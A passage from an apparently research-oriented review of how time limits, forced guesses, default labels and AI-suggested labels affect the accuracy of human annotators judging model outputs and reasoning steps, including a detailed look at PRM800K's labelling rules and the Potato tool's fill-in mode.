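These times suggest that the limit mattered, at least for reading. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could evidently answer the questions. But those readers didn't have a model arguing for one side, and Wen and colleagues never varied the three minutes, so their results don't show how many of the errors would disappear with half an hour per question.

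*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) allows a similar amount of time on mathematics. Participants judge 17 model answers to maths problems, some with an explanation and some without, in a session of about 45 to 50 minutes, or a little under three minutes per answer. The researchers record response times, so they can measure how long people take when they set their own pace.

### Experiments that changed the time

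In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) tested how time pressure affects reasoning through a chain of dependent steps, but their participants never saw a model's output.

Participants learned about a machine with five coloured lights in a row. Each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched or always differed. After learning these pairs almost perfectly, participants answered 40 questions, such as whether the fourth light would be on if the first was on. One group of 81 people had five seconds per question, and another group of 81 had no time limit.

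The odds of a right answer were 7.8 times as high without the time limit in the main analysis, and 4.4 times as high for lights that were at least two steps apart. An odds ratio of 4.4 would, for example, raise accuracy from 65% to 89%.

Prystawski and Goodman had expected people under pressure to manage the one-step questions fairly well and to do especially badly on longer chains. Instead, accuracy dropped at every distance, and the drop was slightly larger for neighbouring lights. They suggest that people still work through the steps but accept a higher chance of error, pₑ, at each one. Two errors cancel out in this task, because a light is either on or off. The answer is therefore right when the number of errors is even, which for n steps gives:

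P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2pₑ)ⁿ)/2

If pₑ is 0.05, people get 95% of one-step questions and 83% of four-step questions right. If time pressure raises pₑ to 0.20, the figures fall to 80% and 56%.

An annotator's errors would rarely cancel out this way. To label a sound ten-step trace "none", an annotator has to accept all ten steps. If the chance of wrongly flagging a step rises from 1% to 3%, and the errors are independent, the chance of the right label falls from 90% to 74%. This extrapolates from results with coloured lights, but it gives a reason to expect small losses of care to cause more wrong labels in long traces.

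People without a time limit took a median of 3.5 seconds, so most of their answers would have met the five-second deadline. Those with the limit took 2.5 seconds, so they seem to have hurried even when they had time left, like the annotator in the previous section who skims every step instead of leaving some unfinished. However, the researchers counted time-outs as wrong answers, which adds to the measured effect. They also acknowledge that people might instead reason carefully until time runs out, and that the task may be too simple to rule this out.

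Prystawski and Goodman cite experiments on syllogisms (short formal arguments) in which a time limit made people rely more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed from the premises. If annotators do the same, they will be most likely to miss faulty reasoning that ends in a plausible answer.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 words. Depending on the condition, judges could also see quotations from the passage and human-written arguments for both answers. In a pilot experiment, accuracy was virtually the same with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

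There are several possible reasons. Nobody can read 5,000 words in one or two minutes, so judges may have searched for key phrases in both cases. The researchers say that 120 seconds may still have been too short. Most judges in the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, didn't use all their time. The median time was between 54 and 69 seconds, depending on the condition.

The pilot also started everyone with 60 seconds and introduced longer limits in later rounds. By then the judges had more practice and the writers had seen which of their arguments persuaded people, so extra time could have looked more or less useful than it was. The result is reasonable evidence that an extra minute didn't help much with this task, but weak evidence about the effect of giving people half an hour.

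Researchers can also compare people who choose to spend more or less time, but the results are hard to interpret. In Parrish and colleagues' main experiment, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which concerns AI-generated disinformation, people correctly judged whether content was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they were faster, a comparison the researchers describe as exploratory. Conscientious people may work more slowly and judge better, while difficult items may take longer and produce more errors. Only randomly assigned time limits would separate the effect of time from these differences.

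### Forced guesses and defaults

Unlike a fixed default label, a forced guess can contain some information about the solution. An annotator who has read half a solution and noticed an odd step will probably guess "False". Guesses also differ between annotators, so some of the unfinished work shows up as disagreement.

Half the solutions in the study by Kirchner and colleagues were wrong, so blind guesses would give the same overall accuracy whether people guessed "right" or "wrong". When most steps are sound, guessing "right" gives higher accuracy, as the model in the previous section showed. A balanced experiment with forced guesses therefore can't predict the accuracy of a project that has mostly sound steps and uses a default label.

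*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect evidence about how much an unsure answer is worth, because judges could abstain. This follow-up limited each judgement to five minutes, which the researchers chose after timing people who read the arguments at their own pace. The payments at first made it worthwhile for judges to abstain when they were less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

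Under the new payments, abstentions rose from about 7–8% of judgements to 20–26%. Both right and wrong answers became less common, but right answers fell by more. If the payments only turned answers into abstentions, about 64% of the newly withheld answers across the four conditions would have been right, compared with 50% for a coin toss and about 82% for the answers that judges still gave. The judges who abstained were unsure, not necessarily out of time. Still, the result suggests that forced guesses carry some information but are much less reliable than considered judgements, so projects should record which labels were guesses.

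Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, asked 63 students to judge model answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes per answer. All the answers included written reasoning, and half were wrong. Some students saw plain text, while others saw highlights that linked the reasoning to facts in the question. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a default label of "incorrect", on the grounds that failing to verify an answer suggests low confidence in it.

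Students with highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for those without. They correctly accepted more of the right answers (84.5% compared with 78.8%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% compared with 72.2%). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that highlights make people more likely to believe an answer.

Counting each time-out as a rejection may explain part of this difference, because students who read more slowly probably ran out of time more often. That would make the plain-text group look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones, which matches the results. For this default to explain the entire gap, 38% of the plain-text judgements on wrong answers and 7% of those on right ones would have had to time out, assuming no time-outs with highlights. The first figure seems too high, so the highlights probably had an effect of their own. The researchers could have checked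 this if they had stored time-outs as missing labels.

The studies in this section handled unfinished or undecided judgements in different ways, which makes their error rates hard to compare:

| Study | Time limit | Treatment of unfinished or undecided judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 45 seconds | Contractors had to guess |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2 minutes | Researchers recorded time-outs as "incorrect" |
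| Wen and colleagues | 3 or 10 minutes | Evaluators could answer "unsure", which counted as rejecting the output |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | Researchers stored "no selection" and scored it as wrong |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes | Judges could abstain |
| Prystawski and Goodman | 5 seconds or none | Researchers scored time-outs as wrong |

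The single-turn study scored every time-out as a wrong judgement, which lowered the judge's score. Nguyen and colleagues instead treated a time-out as a label of "incorrect", so students got credit for it whenever the answer they were judging was wrong.

### Measuring the cost of a time limit

None of these experiments gave different people the same model-written traces under different time limits. A decisive experiment would do that and assign the limits at random. For short maths solutions, the limits might be 45 seconds, two minutes, ten minutes and none, with no suggested label on the form. Each annotator should see each trace only once, because they may remember it. Keeping each annotator on one limit would also be safer, since someone used to 45 seconds may keep hurrying when given ten minutes.

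The traces should vary in length and in the position of the first error, and experts without a time limit should establish the reference labels. If annotators mark each step as they finish it, researchers can see whether an annotator missed an error by never reaching it or by reading past it. When time runs out, the program could record the label as missing and then ask for a guess in a separate field. The researchers could then calculate how any default label would have changed the same data.

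Interrupting some annotators without warning them about the limit would also help. If annotators who know about a two-minute limit miss more errors in the first few steps than those who don't know about it, hurrying must be the cause, since both groups had time to read those steps.

Such an experiment needn't be very large. About 200 judgements of faulty traces under each time limit would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level. With four limits and an equal number of judgements of sound traces, the total is 1,600, a tenth of the number that Kirchner and colleagues collected. The experiment would need more than this in practice, because judgements by the same person or of the same trace aren't independent.

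## Experiments in which annotators are shown a suggested label

Some projects fill in a label in advance and have the annotator decide whether to keep it, because they expect checking an answer to be less work than producing one. The next section describes several projects that do this with reasoning traces, but the most detailed evidence on how people treat suggested labels comes from other material, including tables of company emissions.

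### Keeping or correcting an AI's figure

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check ten tables each. Each table had a suggested value above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the annotator marked the value "correct" or "incorrect". (Scopes 1 to 3 are categories of greenhouse gas emissions.) Experts had already determined the correct values, and the researchers set the suggested values themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

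Beck and colleagues varied three things independently and randomly assigned annotators to the eight resulting groups. Half the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they answered "incorrect", while the others only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. Half the annotators learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

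Annotators who had to type in a value rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click. They accepted more wrong suggestions (undercorrection) but rejected fewer right ones (overcorrection). Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group (p = 0.028), but a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent found no difference in accuracy. The paper's abstract sounds more negative because it mentions the extra undercorrection but not the drop in overcorrection.

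The extra undercorrection still matters to a project that uses people to catch a model's mistakes. A form for reasoning traces would create the same imbalance if it asked for an explanation only after "incorrect", since "correct" would then be the quicker answer. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. Asking for a short reason after either answer might also remove the imbalance.

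Neither the early errors nor the bonus made a clear difference. The researchers suggest that annotators may have judged each table on its own and may already have been trying as hard as they could. The bonus was also small, and most people had little chance of winning it.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the annotators had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. The more sceptical ones rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. However, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a tendency to reject them improved accuracy. Suppose a sceptic undercorrects 5 percentage points less than an enthusiast and overcorrects 5 points more. The sceptic would be 0.7 points more accurate on these seven tables, but 4 points less accurate if 90% of suggestions were right. When suggestions are good, sceptics therefore may not produce better labels,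 although they would probably still find more of the model's mistakes.

Every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused, only what changes the way people respond to them.

### Which wrong suggestions people catch

Annotators rejected 82% of suggestions that misspelt a value, for example by confusing two digits. They rejected about 77% of those that came from the wrong cell of the table, such as the figure for another year. They rejected only 31% when spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

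Deference to the AI can't fully explain the last result. On one table, the AI's suggestion was right, but annotators had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% accepted it, so people who misunderstood the rules were willing to overrule the AI.

These percentages depend on very few tables. If each type of mistake appeared on one scored table, the overall accuracy implies that annotators accepted the two easier correct suggestions about 90% of the time, and that roughly four-fifths of overcorrection came from the electricity table. In that case, the apparent benefit of requiring a typed correction may depend heavily on that table.

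Reasoning steps can go wrong in similar ways. Writing 36 − 20 = 14 resembles a misspelt value, because anyone can see the slip by looking closely. Using a correct number for the wrong quantity resembles taking a figure from the wrong cell. Applying a theorem whose assumptions don't hold resembles a rule-based mistake. So does mislabelling a step that rests on an earlier error, because the right label depends on the project's convention. If the pattern holds for reasoning steps, reviewers would catch most visible slips and miss many conceptual errors. A capable model probably makes few careless slips, so its wrong suggestions may mostly be conceptual errors, which reviewers would often miss. Trained mathematicians should do better than crowdworkers who have read three screens of instructions, though how much better is unclear.

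More annotators would help only with the easier mistakes. If three judge independently and the majority decides, a detection rate of 82% rises to 91%, but a rate of 31% falls to 23%.

Beck and colleagues set no time limit. Annotators spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Practice probably explains some of the change, but the same three tables always came first and may have taken longer to read. The researchers didn't score those three tables, so their data can't be used to test whether working faster made annotators less accurate.

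Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (less than 0.04). But slower annotators were more accurate in the regression, which divided annotators into quarters by total time and controlled for their other characteristics. They undercorrected less but overcorrected more. Because annotators chose their own pace, this is weak evidence about the effect of a time budget.

### How far suggestions change the labels

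The study of community conversations by Schroeder and colleagues did include a group that saw no suggestions. It involved 410 crowdworkers, and its main test used 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels and five annotators per excerpt. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels either already highlighted on the form or as a line of text, with or without a statement that they came from an AI.

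When annotators saw no suggestions, the labels chosen by at least three of the five included 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on the format, even though they were told that an AI had made them. Suggestions from another model, Llama, had a smaller effect, with an overlap of 65%.

Reasonable people may disagree about what an excerpt is about, so labels like these can't be marked right or wrong with much confidence. But the change was large enough to alter a researcher's conclusions. Annotators without suggestions identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text identified it in 19.

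The effect on model evaluation was just as large. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions. The whole increase came from the change in reference labels, since the models were the same. A project that uses a model to suggest first-error labels and then tests that model on the reviewed labels could inflate the model's score too. Related models might also benefit, because Llama agreed more with GPT-4's labels (0.62) than with those of unaided people.

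Annotators liked the suggestions and felt more confident with them, but they didn't work faster. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for some of the extra time.

Suggestions saved time in a study of video annotation. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 university volunteers to divide surveillance-style videos into events and label each event. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with segments and labels proposed by a model. The average time per video fell 23% with the model's suggestions, from 190 to 146 seconds.

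The volunteers accepted only 24.2% of the proposed segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, changed the label or the normal/abnormal flag of 50%, and split or merged 57%, but they never deleted a proposed segment. These shares overlap. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that people may edit actively while still working within the model's structure.

Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Annotators placed the start and end of events more consistently, but the variety of labels hardly changed. The model therefore seems to have influenced where people drew boundaries more than how they interpreted events. The study is too small to rule out subtler effects on interpretation, and the videos had no independent reference labels for checking whether the more consistent boundaries were better.

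A suggested label can remove much of the manual work of drawing segments on a video. But marking a step in a reasoning trace takes only a click, and nearly all the time goes into reading and checking. A suggestion can therefore save much time only if it leads the annotator to read or check less. That may be reasonable when the suggestion points to an obvious slip in step 2, but it is risky when the suggestion is "none", which an annotator can confirm only by checking every step.

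### Suggestions under time pressure

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people follow an AI more when they have less time. They were studying anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. Their 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a course, based on facts such as past failures and absences. After 15 practice questions, everyone answered 36 more while shown an AI's prediction. Each block of nine questions had a different time limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question, in random order, and nobody could move on early.

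For eight of the questions, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 questions, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under every time limit, so the extra time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general.

The size of this effect is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions under each time limit, which gave 94 judgements per limit. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from 15 extra seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Everyone also saw a prediction on every question, so the experiment didn't measure how the time limits affect people working without AI. They might also have made more mistakes in 10 seconds, so the increase in undercorrection may reflect hurried judgement as much as anchoring.

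A larger experiment by the same team had 479 participants, including a group that saw no predictions. The other groups saw predictions from an AI that made its own mistakes and lacked three useful facts that the participants had. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds otherwise. Others got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". The table shows how often each group was right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

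| Group | Time on these questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Prediction, fixed time | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| Prediction, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| Prediction, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Among people given 25 seconds, those who saw a wrong prediction were 24 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no prediction. This is clearer evidence of anchoring than the smaller experiment provides, because both groups had the same amount of time. Giving people more time recovered only about one point. Giving them more time and telling them that the AI was unsure recovered about seven. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the confidence label from that of the extra time, since nobody saw the label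 without the extra time.

The two experiments may have produced different results on time because they used different kinds of mistakes. A correct prediction that has been reversed conflicts with the patterns people have just learned, so a few more seconds may be enough to notice it. The AI's own mistakes were probably less obvious. The larger experiment also compared 25 seconds with about 18, which is a smaller difference than the one between 25 and 10.

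Overall accuracy was about 61–62% in every group, with or without predictions. Correct AI predictions helped people and wrong ones misled them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the predictions had no effect.

Suggested labels also influence experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

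The AI reduced the specialists' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the specialists also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. At those averages, a specialist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would move to about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it.

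Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often, after a wrong suggestion, an expert's estimate moved to the wrong side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%, split evenly between the timed and untimed images. Experts corrected 29 wrong judgements after seeing the AI's suggestion. The 7% probably understates the risk from a wrong suggestion, because the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to check this.

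In the harmful cases, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes these mistakes more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the increase in reliance is stronger because it comes from nearly all the estimates.

Other studies report mixed effects of time on how people use automated advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people rely on an AI's advice less appropriately and lowered their accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues cite work in which people relied less on automation in time-critical situations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people who saw the AI's recommendation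 after making their own decision were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. More time may help people find reasons to reject advice they have already seen, but it may also help them consider advice that contradicts their first answer.

In the earlier model of annotators who run out of time, a suggested label matters only on steps they don't finish. If it also misleads them on steps they do finish, the model overestimates how many errors they catch. In the example given with that model, annotators caught 54% of the errors that the suggesting model had missed. If a wrong suggestion reduced their sensitivity on finished steps in the same proportion as in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (from 61.8% to 37.5%), they would catch only 33%. This figure is only an illustration, because students' exam results are very different from reasoning steps, but it shows why more time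 may not fully undo the effect of a bad suggestion.

### Withholding or delaying the label

Showing annotators a model's reasons along with its answer, which is one way to try to reduce anchoring, can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually true. When they saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences the model had judged wrongly than they did without assistance.

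*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the model's two most likely answers. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when correction matters most, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

A stricter design shows annotators a language model's explanation but not its label. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had four annotators label 500 conversational remarks as positive, negative or neutral, and four annotators judge whether remarks expressed an opinion. The annotators then reviewed their labels while reading the model's explanation of how each remark could be interpreted. They were told to change a label only if the explanation revealed something they had overlooked or clarified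 a borderline case.

Average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. These gains are hard to reconcile with how few labels the annotators changed: 0.74% for sentiment and 1.05% for opinions. Changing one label can remove at most one disagreement within a pair, so the share of remarks on which a pair disagrees can fall, on average, by at most twice the share of labels changed, or about 1.5 percentage points for sentiment.

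Kappa can rise from 0.76 to 0.98 with so few changes only if chance agreement was already about 93% or higher, which means around 97% of the remarks must have had the same sentiment label. A typical pair of annotators would then have disagreed on only about eight of the 500 remarks at the start, and settling seven of them would have raised kappa to 0.98. The same calculation for opinions implies that at least 90% of the labels were the same. If the labels were more evenly spread, the reported figures can't all be right.

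Even if the figures are right, higher agreement doesn't show that the labels improved, because a shared explanation, like a shared suggestion, can mislead everyone in the same way. It can also reveal the hidden label, for example by dwelling on a speaker's indirect complaint. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava had no reference labels, and they accept that agreement doesn't necessarily mean correctness. They also had no group that reviewed its labels without an explanation, so a second look alone might have settled some of the disagreements.

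A project can instead let people judge first and bring in the model's label afterwards. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used this order to label what short texts reveal about a speaker, such as age group or diet, in 11 languages. One annotator per language labelled the texts without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which the annotator and the model disagreed, and checked others at random. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

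This procedure protects the annotator's first judgement and makes the human label the default when doubt remains. It also sends experts the cases where a label is probably wrong. But when the annotator and the model make the same mistake, only a random check can find it. Knowing that a model disagreed may also influence the senior expert. Gao and colleagues didn't compare their procedure with one that shows suggestions from the start, so its effect on quality is unknown.

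Delaying a suggestion also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding than when they saw it afterwards, and were about as accurate. That result supports showing suggestions early if the AI is usually right and speed matters. It is less useful for a project that tests the AI against human labels, because labels from people who saw the AI's answer first are not independent of it.

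A project that shows annotators the model's label after they have answered can store both their first and second answers. It can treat the first answer as an independent judgement, count how many labels changed in each direction, and have someone else check a sample of the changes. With reference labels, it could also measure whether the changes made the labels more accurate. The agreement statistic should use the first answers, because the second answers share the model's influence. Storing both would also help with the statistical corrections for suggestion bias described later.

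### The closest experiments on reasoning traces

None of these experiments randomly varied a suggested label on a reasoning trace. The closest ones varied how a trace looked. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, highlighting made students more likely to accept wrong answers, even though the form showed no suggested label.

The materials from two experiments would suit a test of suggested labels, although neither experiment included them, because the researchers inserted the errors and know exactly where each one is. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) randomly assigned students to read solutions to grade-school maths problems in a plain format or one of three interactive formats. Each student reviewed ten solutions, some of which contained errors, and 125 students remained in the analysis. In *Do Reasoning Representations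 Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants chose the step that contained the error, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) showed people a machine's verdicts on reasoning steps. Their program, ReasonDiag, checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It displays the suspicious steps in a diagram of the trace. When sources conflict or the program can't find any, it marks the claim as an error and leaves the user to check it. A hurried user who accepts every flag would therefore mark some sound steps as wrong. Chen and colleagues tested the program's error detection and interviewed 16 users, who found the program helpful. They did not randomly assign people to work with or without the flags, so the interviews can't show how often people accept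 a wrong flag.

Annotators can't verify a suggested first-error label by checking only the suggested step, a problem that the emissions tables and exam predictions did not have. Suppose the form proposes step 3 as the first error in the baker's trace. An annotator who works out the true number of rolls at that point gets 24, sees that the trace has 22, and may accept the suggestion, even though the first error is in step 2. An experiment should therefore include suggestions that point to a later consequence of the real error, suggestions that point to a sound step, and false suggestions of "none". If annotators mostly check the step they are pointed to, they should reject a sound step fairly often but accept a later consequence much more readily. Giving some annotators a short time limit and others a long one would show whether extra time leads people to check the earlier steps as well.

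## Rules, interfaces and timings in real annotation projects

Time limits and defaults also affect labels through the ordinary rules of annotation projects. PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected around the start of 2023, included a time limit in its definition of a good step.

### Thirty seconds to check a step

Annotators rated each step of a model's solution to a maths problem "Great", "Okay" or "Bad", which the dataset stores as 1, 0 and −1. The second of the project's two phases produced about 95% of the labels. Its instructions required a Great step to be correct, suit its context, show some insight and take no more than about 30 seconds to verify. Annotators could allow more time if they were rusty on the topic, and they could use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick search. But the instructions told them to mark a step Bad if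 it needed pencil and paper or relied on a theorem too obscure for a quick search.

An annotator who spent five minutes confirming that a terse step was right should therefore still have marked it Bad. A stored −1 can mean that a step is false, or that it is true but badly explained, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them. (Off-topic steps and obvious dead ends also count as Bad.)

This rule makes sense for training a process reward model because it discourages solutions that people can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues later pursued the same goal with their checkability training. But the rule causes problems for anyone who uses the labels as a reference standard for finding errors, because a judge that accepts a terse but valid step would be marked wrong.

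Labelling a step Bad because it is too hard to check can also hide real errors, since phase 2 labelling ended at the first Bad step in a solution. Suppose the real error is in step 8, and each of the seven sound steps before it has a 5% chance of being too hard to check. An annotator who follows the rules will then stop before step 8 about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷), and the real error gets no label. The 5% is invented, but even at a low rate, the chance of stopping early grows with the number of steps before the error.

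Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the correct final answer but no reference solution. They withheld the solution to avoid biasing annotators towards one method, and thought the answer could help annotators resolve their own misunderstandings. In phase 2, 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, because the team selected wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly. Annotators could therefore usually tell that a solution contained an error before they found it, which may have made them more likely to mark a doubtful step Bad.

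An annotator who missed the error would reach the wrong final answer, which the instructions said to mark Bad. If the error was in step 4 of a ten-step solution, the record would then show nine acceptable steps and a first error in step 10.

However, the first error in a solution is sometimes in its last step. The instructions give the example of solving x² + x = 0. A solution factorises this as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every statement before the answer is true, so the first Bad step is the answer, which omits x = 0. An unusually high number of first errors on final steps could come from careless reading or from omissions like this one, and researchers would have to reread a sample to find out which.

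### Okay steps

Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it indicates ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading. In their summary of the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress towards the solution. The phase 2 instructions match the second description. Their example is a solution that looks for the last digit of a large power of 2 by listing small powers one at a time. The first few steps are Great because they help to reveal a pattern, but later ones are Okay because they only stall. Annotators may switch from Great to Okay anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

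Two careful annotators could therefore give different labels without disagreeing about the mathematics. Lightman and colleagues decided how to treat neutral labels only when they scored solutions, and then counted them as positive. When the reward model selected the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of problems with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with them counted as negative, a difference of four problems. When they scored each solution by its lowest-rated step instead of multiplying the step scores, counting neutral steps as negative was slightly better (77.8% against 77.6%).

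How researchers count neutral steps hardly affects which solutions are selected, but it greatly affects the number of errors found. If they counted neutral steps as negative, a step that only restated the problem would count as a mistake.

### Giving up, and other things the records show

The PRM800K files record how work on each solution ended. An annotator could find an error, reach a correct final answer, report a bad problem or "give up". Giving up was for annotators who were stuck because a problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. Annotators could also flag a single step they didn't know how to label, but they rarely did.

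Lightman and colleagues discarded the step labels from unfinished tasks before training, so giving up produced a missing label rather than a default one. They also discarded the labels used for quality control. The two exclusions reduced the dataset from 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. These totals don't show how much of the 26% reduction in labels came from unfinished work, but anyone can work it out from the unfiltered files, which OpenAI released. The exclusions avoid false labels, but they probably leave fewer examples of the problems that people found hardest to check.

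The files also give an anonymous identifier for the annotator, a submission time and the total time spent on the solution. In one example record, the annotator spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on a 16-step solution but labelled only the first three steps. The third step wrongly gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The annotator also rated four alternatives to that step, so the seven ratings took an average of 40 seconds each, including the time spent reading the problem. Because the record gives only the total time, there is no way to tell whether the annotator spent three minutes on one step and a few seconds on the others.

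The quality-control questions would make it possible to check whether annotators who worked faster on a given solution missed more of its errors, because many annotators labelled the same solutions and the researchers had already marked which steps could reasonably count as incorrect. Comparing times between different solutions would be misleading, since some are harder than others. Even for a single solution, the comparison would not isolate the effect of time, because annotators chose their own pace.

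Before phase 2, every annotator had to label 30 of these questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The team then mixed another 10 to 20 problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. It used the results to remove annotators whose quality slipped too far and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes. The checks tested whether annotators marked the bad steps as incorrect, so someone who rated every step Great would fail. This suits a project where missed errors are the main risk.

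Thirty questions can only screen annotators roughly. If each question is scored as pass or fail, an annotator whose long-run agreement is 70% has a 28% chance of reaching the threshold, and one whose long-run agreement is 80% has a 24% chance of missing it. The later checks were therefore important even if annotators' work stayed the same over time.

### One click, ten labels

PRM800K leaves the steps after the first error unlabelled. In the default mode of the annotation tool Potato, one click on the first error labels every earlier step correct, and labels that step and every later one incorrect.

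Suppose a ten-step trace first goes wrong at step 4, and every later step depends on that error. If an annotator overlooks it and clicks step 7, the program marks steps 4, 5 and 6 correct, so one misjudgement produces three wrong labels. In general, the number of wrong labels is the distance between the clicked step and the real first error. A false alarm in a sound trace can produce even more. If all ten steps are sound and the annotator clicks step 4, seven labels are wrong, because the program marks that step and every later one incorrect.

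This rule counts any step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect. The table compares it with the PRM800K rule of stopping at the first error.

| Annotator's mistake | Program fills in every label | Annotator stops at the first error |
|---|---|---|
| First error is step 4, annotator chooses step 7 | 3 wrong | 3 wrong, 3 missing |
| First error is step 7, annotator chooses step 4 | 3 wrong | 1 wrong, 6 missing |
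| Trace is sound, annotator chooses step 4 | 7 wrong | 1 wrong, 6 missing |

Stopping at the first step flagged as wrong limits the damage when annotators flag a step too early, because the later steps have no labels instead of false ones. It doesn't help when annotators read past an error.

Filling in labels also inflates agreement. If one annotator clicks step 4 of a ten-step trace and another clicks step 7, their labels still match on seven steps. The first annotator's labels are 30% "correct" and the second's are 60% "correct", so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.44, even though the annotators disagreed about where the error was, which was the only question they answered. Projects that use this mode should calculate agreement on the clicked step, not on the labels the program derives from it.

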